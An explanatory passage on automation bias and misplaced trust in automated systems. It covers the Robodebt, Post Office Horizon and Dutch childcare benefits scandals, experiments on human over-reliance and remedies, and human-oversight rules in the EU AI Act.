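| Settlement approved in 2026 | Up to 549 |
| Net cost with the settlement | Up to 1,114 |

A promised gain of $1.7 billion therefore became a loss of about $1.1 billion, not counting the royal commission's budget of roughly $30 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a much higher cost of more than $2.4 billion. This matches the sum of the new settlement and two amounts reported in The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*, $112 million from an earlier settlement and $1.76 billion in forgiven debts. Most of the $2.4 billion is therefore money the government had no right to collect. Giving it up created a budget shortfall, but it isn't a loss to society in the way that wasted administration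 is.

False debts made the scheme look better while it was running. In the shop owner's model, a hidden error is a cost that the owner fails to count, but a false Robodebt that someone paid looked like a benefit because it brought in money. If the student in the example had paid her $5,850 debt, the scheme would have appeared to recover $5,850 more.

Compensation has been slow, and many of the first payments were small. In the first settlement, 54% of recipients got less than $300 and one in four got less than $50, according to Money magazine. About 125,000 people will share the new $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. Services Australia says that Gordon Legal, the law firm administering the settlement, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. The firm doesn't expect to start paying people who chose an individual assessment until mid-2028, 13 years after the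 scheme began. No payment can make up for all of the harm. SBS News reports that people fell into extreme debt and went without food, and that some died by suicide.

### Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office in Britain began to install Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Until then, sub-postmasters, who run branches as independent businesses, had done their accounts largely on paper. The original plan had also included a payment card to reduce benefit fraud, but the government dropped the card before the rollout. Horizon was still supposed to make accounts faster and more accurate, and to let head office see them.

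Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall. Faults in the software could create a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015, for example, a worker from the Dalmellington branch in Scotland took £8,000 to a smaller branch and recorded its arrival. The screen failed to close, so she pressed Enter again, and each time Horizon recorded another delivery. After four entries it showed £32,000, leaving her £24,000 short.

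Sub-postmasters' contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded that they repay any shortfall they couldn't explain, and it prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Investigators, prosecutors and courts accepted Horizon's figures as evidence, and most of those figures were correct.

But a system can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose that in one year software faults caused a large false shortfall at 20 of 10,000 branches, and someone stole a large sum at another 20. Horizon's accounts would be right at 99.8% of branches, but a prosecutor who treated all 40 large shortfalls as theft would be wrong in 20 cases. The prosecutor needs to know how often a large shortfall is false, and the system's overall reliability doesn't measure that.

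Sub-postmasters could not easily discover this because each saw the accounts of only one branch, and many recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else was having such problems. Fujitsu kept records of known faults, and its engineers could change branch data remotely, although the Post Office long denied that they could. Journalists reported on sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009, and independent investigators hired by the Post Office identified faults in 2013. The High Court did not rule that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" until December 2019, after 555 people had sued. The judge found later versions better.

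The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 sub-postmasters were wrongly prosecuted. BBC News' *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and ten of them had attempted it. More than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

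The 2019 lawsuit ended in a settlement of £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) reports that more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million in redress by that date, up from £1,176 million the previous August. *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026) reports a further £126.1 million in legal costs for running the redress schemes, excluding the claimants' own legal fees.

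Late claims give an idea of how much harm stayed hidden. The largest scheme, for people who had covered false shortfalls, had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and has received 12,192 more since. Anyone who judged the harm by the March 2021 figure would have missed five out of six claims. Many of the later claimants probably came forward because of publicity, especially a television drama in January 2024, and the offer of a fixed £75,000 without a detailed assessment. They would not have needed either if they had known earlier that they had a claim and thought it worth making.

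The harm has still not been fully corrected. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024, but it didn't cover everyone. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes continuing delays in reviewing about 100 prosecutions brought by the government's welfare department. At the end of July 2026, 1,326 claims under the largest compensation scheme were still awaiting assessment. In June, a parliamentary committee had urged ministers to clear the backlog by the end of 2026 and Fujitsu to make an immediate interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

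The Post Office needed some kind of accounting system, and Horizon did useful work at branches where nothing went wrong. The redress figures don't include the value of that work, so it isn't possible to calculate a net loss for Horizon as it is for Robodebt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefits in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to them. This gets money to families quickly but leaves room for mistakes and fraud. In 2013 news broke that organised gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits, and politicians demanded tougher controls. The tax office expected its extra anti-fraud work to pay for itself, so it had a reason to recover as much money as it could.

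A risk-scoring model was one of two things that then combined to harm parents. It estimated how likely an application was to contain errors and sent the riskiest to staff for checking, but didn't show them why an application was high-risk. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, which was discriminatory and unlawful.

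The other was an all-or-nothing repayment rule. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the benefit covers 85%, or €8,500. The parents must pay the remaining €1,500 but have proof of paying only €1,400. If the tax office recalculated the benefit on the €9,900 they could prove, it would be €8,415, and they would owe €85. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they had to repay the full €8,500. Parents who had received benefits for several years could owe tens of thousands of euros, and the tax office often refused them an affordable repayment plan because it regarded them as fraudsters.

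The model didn't calculate these debts or decide that anyone had committed fraud. Investigators also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, without needing an algorithm. Staff and ministers believed they were dealing with fraud partly because they had gone looking for it, and when a parent failed to supply a document, that seemed to confirm their suspicion.

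In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of parents in one such group. That same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, warned in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee published a damning report in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

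Families lost homes, jobs and relationships. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, or at least €1.2 billion in total. The whole recovery operation, which includes further compensation, cancelled debts and administration, costs several times as much. The tax office may have recovered some money from real fraud, but any plausible saving from childcare benefits would be far smaller than the cost of the recovery.

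### How much of this was misplaced trust?

Courts rejected the central practice in all three cases between October and December 2019. By then, some people inside each organisation had known about serious problems for years. One way to separate misplaced trust from other causes is to ask what would have changed if everyone had known exactly how reliable the system was.

A more accurate way of estimating income would probably not have been enough to fix Robodebt. It would still have been unlawful, because the law required the department to establish what people had really earned in each fortnight. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, put much of the blame on concealment. In a passage quoted by Mamamia, she wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. The commission also found that a former minister, Stuart Robert, had publicly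 defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics that he "knew could not be right", as the Goulburn Post reports. Over-trust doesn't explain why people would defend a system they know is wrong.

Trust did play a part outside that circle. Claimants who paid without being able to check the sum were relying on the department, and taxpayers had little reason to question the promised savings. The commission recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such savings, so that the finance department can test them. Poor information about welfare fraud may also have encouraged trust, because a voter who believes that many claimants cheat will not be surprised when a computer finds hundreds of thousands of debts. The Australian foreign ministry's summary of the report notes evidence that such fraud was minuscule, although ministers had given a different impression over the years.

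Misplaced trust explains more of the Horizon scandal, because a court that knew about the software's faults would have had good reason to acquit. But the Post Office was partly responsible for the courts' trust. According to The Independent, Williams concluded that a number of senior people there knew of problems with the system while the organisation kept insisting that its data were accurate. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, says in *We apologise unreservedly* that many people "made choices over two decades" which caused serious harm, and that the organisation did not listen to postmasters.

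English law also made Horizon's evidence hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The presumption spares courts from calling an engineer to vouch for every till receipt. But sub-postmasters needed fault records to challenge it, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held those records. Under this rule, a court could rely on Horizon's records without having any particular trust in the system.

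Even with a perfectly accurate risk model, the repayment rule would have cost the Dutch family in the example €8,500, because they really couldn't prove that they had paid the last €100. In *Unprecedented Injustice*, the parliamentary committee blamed ministers, the tax office, parliament and the courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law. It didn't attribute the scandal mainly to faith in software. The discriminatory model still mattered, because it affected which parents faced the rule.

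All three organisations also left ordinary people to prove that they had done nothing wrong. This is unfair to the individual and hides the system's errors from the organisation. Suppose a department issues 1,000 debt notices, 600 of them false, and a third of the people wrongly accused still have the documents to prove they don't owe the money. The department cancels 200 debts and may conclude that its system is wrong 20% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

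Self-interest also encouraged organisations to accept the systems. Like the bookkeeper whose clients pay for most of the errors, each organisation kept the money it recovered while other people bore the cost of its mistakes. Officials would still have had that incentive if their trust had been better calibrated, but better-calibrated trust could have helped outsiders such as judges, journalists and voters to ask for the error rate sooner.

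### Do officials follow algorithms by default?

Human reviewers might fail to correct a bad system because they follow whatever the computer recommends, or because they follow its recommendations selectively, when these fit a stereotype they already hold. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both possibilities in three experiments in the Netherlands.

In the first experiment, 605 people considered predictions of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence about them. Some participants believed the predictions came from an algorithm, and others believed they came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 people, the researchers also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if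 the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal became national news. They showed no special deference to the algorithm either, but they didn't appear to follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms. This is plausible, but the civil servants also differed from the earlier participants in training and experience. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show whether any extra alertness will last.

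These results are compatible with the evidence that people over-rely on automated aids. Skitka compared students who had an aid with students who had none, and found that the aid caused errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person, so people could follow both too readily without the study showing a difference. Participants in that study also saw contradictory evidence, whereas the Dutch tax officials received a risk label without reasons.

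*'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers also relied selectively on automated advice. Using a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime, they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers who reject advice that seems wrong can catch a system's mistakes, but the same habit will lead them to reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice and accept bad advice that confirms one.

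This matters because many legal safeguards rely on a person to review automated decisions. A reviewer could reduce a system's errors but leave them less evenly spread between groups. For example, if a system wrongly flagged 100 people from a majority group and 100 from a minority, a reviewer who was more likely to believe the flags against the minority would correct fewer of the errors against them.

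| Group | Wrongly flagged by the system | Corrected by the reviewer | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Minority | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 200 | 90 | 110 |

People from the minority make up 64% of those who suffer a wrong decision after review, even though the reviewer removes 45% of the errors and so appears to provide effective oversight. The software produces the same number of false flags in each group, so an auditor would find the disparity only by comparing the final decisions for each group.

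## What helps people judge automated systems better?

A person who reviews a system's decisions may catch more of its mistakes with training, a different procedure, or a system that flags uncertain decisions. Citizens who never see the system at work need other help, such as error rates that an independent body has measured.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. However, in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors.

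Training can reduce errors without preventing them all, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. A wrong recommendation also gives a trained person something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when a system misses a problem. A fixed routine, such as reading every gauge once a minute whether or not there has been an alert, might help more with these omissions.

Practice with a reliable system consists mostly of successes, which may strengthen the habit of not checking. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether experiencing failures during training would help. They trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen failures later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still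 not completely.

Errors in a language model's advice can also mislead people with AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores were 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice and 73.3% for the group with errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show how they would have done.

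Information about a particular system may help more than a general warning. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 publications on ways to match people's trust to what a system can do. In one of the experiments, people who learned about an automated car's abilities and limits had fewer accidents when the car was not very capable. Tesla's 2023 recall included no such training. CSET recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system.

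### Accountability and second reviewers

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers used airline-style cockpit simulations to test whether pilots check automation more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in a later analysis, so it may just mean that careful pilots feel more responsible.

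Accountability had more effect on the students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Pilots may already feel responsible for every flight, which would leave an experimenter little to add. Money can have a similar effect to accountability, as it did in Marcoccia's experiments, but it didn't stop people there from following wrong advice.

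Accountability rules can also discourage independent judgement. If officials must explain every decision that departs from the computer's advice but never have to explain following it, the safest choice for them is to follow it. An organisation that wants independent judgement would have to ask for reasons in both cases, at least for a random sample of decisions.

Adding a second person doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In the 2000 training experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the automation didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. If two reviewers each independently accept 60% of wrong recommendations, both will accept the same wrong recommendation only 36% of the time. But if both find the same wrong answers plausible, or each leaves the checking to the other, the figure could stay close to 60%.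 Organisations can make reviewers more independent by hiding each one's conclusion from the other.

### Should people answer before they see the advice?

Cognitive forcing procedures make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such procedures with 199 people who were changing meals to cut carbohydrates. Participants had to give their own answer first, wait for the AI's advice, or ask to see it. These procedures reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with showing the advice and an explanation.

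Participants gave the lowest ratings to the versions that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason not to use them. The procedures were more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Answering first may make people cling to their answers, as the workers in Kong's study may have done. Suppose a procedure increases the share of wrong advice that people reject by *a*, and the share of right advice that they reject by *b*. Suppose too that people get the answer right whenever they reject wrong advice. If the system is right with probability *p*, the procedure improves accuracy only when

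*a*(1 − *p*) > *bp*.

The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases if *a* is 30 percentage points and *b* is 5.

| System's reliability | Extra errors people correct | Right answers they newly reject | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 35 | +55 |
| 96% | 12 | 48 | −36 |

The procedure stops improving accuracy once the system is more than about 86% reliable. It could still be worthwhile above that point if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice. But general suspicion becomes less useful as systems improve, so people need help telling right answers from wrong ones.

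Relying too little on automation can also be disastrous. CSET's case studies include the AEGIS combat system, which the US Navy operates in a way that favours human judgement. In 1988 the crew of an AEGIS warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them, although the system's data showed it climbing.

### Can a system show when to doubt it?

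A system that reports its confidence can show people which answers are most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain. If eight of the ten errors are among those 20, a user who checks only the marked answers can find most of the errors with a fifth of the work of checking all 100. If the marks are random, checking the marked answers will find only about two errors.

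According to Wischnewski and colleagues, information about a system's uncertainty or confidence improved trust calibration in some experiments but not in others. Uncertainty displays sometimes added to workload, and they led to over-trust when the displays were unreliable. Regular updates on reliability worked better than a fixed figure. In another experiment, a cue that appeared only when people relied on the system too much or too little helped them more than continuous information about its performance.

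A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from an imaginary AI search engine. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate overall. They seem to have done better because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

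*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models when they read the models' standard explanations. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's own confidence, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Having models express uncertainty works only as well as they can estimate their own accuracy. In Kelly and colleagues' test, models hedged or offered an alternative on less than a fifth of the questions they failed. A model that overestimates its accuracy will still state wrong answers confidently.

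*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives people several options when a system is unsure. The system produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. It acts automatically if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if there are more. People did better on certain tasks when they could choose only from the set. At a 95% setting, however, up to one set in 20 could lack the right answer, and a person who must choose from such a set can't correct the mistake.

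### Do explanations help people spot errors?

In the review by Wischnewski and colleagues, some kinds of explanation helped people judge a system and others had no clear effect. In one experiment, explanations helped only when the system was unreliable, and in another they helped less as the task became harder. The review also cites research in which more information about how a system worked made people worse at noticing its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

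Explanations seem most useful when they make an answer easier to check, as the highlighted paths did in Vasconcelos's hardest mazes. An explanation that merely sounds reasonable can have the opposite effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested language-model answers on 308 people and found that explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers included sources or the explanations contradicted themselves.

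Sources help only readers who open and understand them. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct rule on bereavement fares, but Jake Moffatt still followed the chatbot's wrong answer. Designers would not normally add the contradictions that helped Kim's participants, but a system could flag when it gives contradictory answers to the same question.

Other techniques increase trust without improving people's ability to judge a system. Several experiments in Wischnewski's review tested whether apologies, promises or explanations could restore trust after an error. Results varied, but even an apology that restores trust doesn't make the system's next answer more reliable. The review calls trust unwarranted if it comes from things like a human-like appearance or a good reputation, since neither changes how well the system works.

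### How can researchers tell whether a remedy works?

Wischnewski and colleagues warn that the most common way of measuring calibration can't detect over-trust. Researchers usually compare people's trust in two systems and count trust as calibrated if people trust the more reliable system more. The invented figures below show the problem, with trust measured as the number of correct answers people expect in every hundred.

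| | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 95% | 70% |
| Average trust before training | 90% | 90% |
| Average trust after training | 96% | 88% |

After training, people can tell which system is better, so by the usual measure the training has worked. But they still expect the worse system to give 18 more correct answers per hundred than it does. In Lee and See's terms, the training improved resolution but did little for calibration.

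Some researchers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability, which Wischnewski and colleagues prefer to a simple comparison of the two. The correlation can also mislead, because someone who overestimates every system by 20 correct answers would have a perfect correlation and still over-trust them all.

A third method compares people's decisions with the best ones they could have made. In one experiment, participants could inspect images for dangerous vehicles themselves or leave them to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers calculated the best number of images to delegate, so they could tell when people delegated too many. Only 18 of the 96 publications used a measure like this. Such measures show over-reliance more directly than over-trust, because people may delegate just to save work.

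None of the studies in the review took place in the field, and only two concerned medicine. They also predate today's language models.

Measurement remains a problem in newer work. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) surveyed 938 people who had watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or payments. They treat "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust and recommend moderate to high trust as a general aim. They also say that the answers need interpretation in context, which is necessary because the survey didn't measure how well either technology worked, and even moderate trust is too much if a system is usually wrong.

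### A trial that doesn't depend on impressions

Researchers can measure a system's benefit without asking anyone how useful it seems. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the screening method.

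Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. ecancer reported the same month that interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

The trial also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. Screening had missed some of these, so counting them reveals errors that nobody would have noticed at the time. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such cancers affect fewer than two women in 1,000, so even with more than 100,000 participants in the trial, each group would have had fewer than 100 cases. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of a dozen cases.

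Radiologists can rely too much on AI for some scans even while screening as a whole improves. In one of the smaller experiments, Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cancers that the AI had missed, and radiologists found fewer of them with AI than without. The Swedish trial included such cases only as often as they occurred in practice, along with the many in which the AI was right.

The trial tested one way of using AI in one country's screening programme. It doesn't show whether radiologists will keep their skills after ten years of working with AI, or whether another product would do as well. Trials are also slow, and a company may have replaced its software before the results are out.

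### What could governments and regulators publish?

A random audit can give voters much of the information they lack about an automated public service. The agency described earlier saves $500,000 a year by automating 100,000 decisions, 1% of which are wrong. Whether the public gains depends on whether the clerks who used to make these decisions were wrong 2% or 0.5% of the time. If auditors re-examined a random 2,000 of the clerks' old decisions, they would expect to find about 40 errors at the 2% rate and 10 at the 0.5% rate. Chance is unlikely to hide a difference that large. At $25 a decision, the audit would cost $50,000, a tenth of one year's savings.

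The auditors should make their own decision before they see the original, which may sway them. They should also publish error rates for different groups and kinds of case, because a single average can hide large differences. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by the US standards agency NIST, found that for many of the algorithms it tested, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common among some ethnic groups than others.

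Incident reports can reveal faults quickly, as a shared record of sub-postmasters' complaints might have done in the Horizon scandal. But a regulator can't calculate an error rate from incident reports, such as the crash records for Tesla's cars, without also knowing how often people used the system and what share of incidents went unreported.

Appeals reveal only some of a system's errors, since people who don't know that an error has affected them won't appeal. Appeals are primarily meant to correct individual decisions, and they can improve the whole system only if the agency looks for a common cause and applies the correction to people who never complained. For example, Robodebt claimants won many separate cases while the scheme continued.

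Regulators can also act against companies that exaggerate what their products can do. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado for advertising that its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the commission, independent testing found that the tool was only 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. A teacher who believed the advertisement might have accused honest students of cheating. The commission's order requires Workado to have evidence for such claims in future, but it can't undo judgements customers have already made.

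### What does European law say about automation bias?

According to Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the European Union's AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 14 of the Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, asylum and criminal justice. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also enable overseers to keep in mind that people may accept the output too readily, which the Act calls automation bias.

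Article 14 does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the areas that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems) must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, under a separate duty.

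Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, not to reduce the bias, so a provider might think a warning in the manual is enough. They argue that because the law demands effective oversight, it should instead require effective measures against the bias. The training experiments give some support to both approaches, since teaching people about automation bias reduced one kind of error but left the other unchanged.

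The explicit duty to create awareness also falls only on the provider, which controls the design and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload. If an agency gives a clerk 72 seconds per case, even an excellent warning from the provider will achieve little. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier think this can plausibly be read as a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias too.

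The rule will be hard to enforce. If a reviewer approves one wrong recommendation, a court can't easily tell whether they deferred to the computer or made an honest mistake of their own. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs of inattention in the timing of a reviewer's decisions. Providers might also respond to the rule by encouraging reviewers to reject too many recommendations. The inequality above implies that this would increase errors if the system were very reliable.

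For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because a second crew member helped little in Skitka and colleagues' experiment. But the requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

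### Can human oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect. Governments can still point to a human reviewer to justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm without fixing it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the decision.

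Human reviewers can increase misplaced trust if they reassure the public but catch few errors. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was involved. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that a reviewer may end up protecting the system by taking the blame for its failures. They distinguish reviewers who can only approve or stop a result from people who make the final choice or contribute throughout. A law that requires only "a human in the loop" might treat these roles alike, even though a driver who can only accept or reject one route has much less influence than one who helps to plan the journey.

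Green proposes that, before anyone is harmed, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The main reply is that human oversight fails in some conditions and works in others. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which people did catch a system's errors. In one well-known case, which Green also discusses, a technical fault gave child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. They had information about each family besides the score, which many reviewers of automated decisions lack.

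Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective if they meet four conditions. They must have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. These conditions help explain why many oversight arrangements fail. A clerk with too little time may have the authority to reject a recommendation but not know enough to judge it. An official whose manager penalises delays may have both the authority and the knowledge but still prefer to approve the recommendation.

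Laux accepts that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and suggests designing institutions to allow for this, much as democracies limit the power of officials who can't be fully trusted. Those who want to use a system would have to justify it. Overseers would serve for limited periods and make important decisions together, and courts could review what they did. Such checks cost money, and the evidence on two-person crews suggests that collective decisions are worth the expense only if the overseers judge independently of each other.

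Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that no single reviewer can see every kind of error. A radiologist can correct one patient's report, but someone else must look at results over weeks or months to notice that a system is getting worse or treating a group unfairly. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warn that bad oversight arrangements give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

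The two sides therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. Green accepts human review that demonstrably works, and the replies don't defend review that exists only on paper. They differ mainly in emphasis. Green is more concerned with whether an agency should adopt the system, and the replies with how to make oversight effective. Green's approach gives the clearer answer if testing shows that reviewers can't catch a system's serious errors, because the agency then can't use their review to justify using the system. The system would have to be safe enough without reviewers, which brings back the demand that it make considerably fewer errors than a proficient human.

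Agencies can test their reviewers by planting errors. Airport security services do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could add 50 invented cases with wrong recommendations to its reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers caught 45, the agency would have good evidence that they were paying attention, at least to errors of that kind. If they caught only ten, it would know that a reviewer's signature was very weak evidence that a decision was right. The planted cases would also regularly expose reviewers to errors, which they rarely see when a system is reliable.
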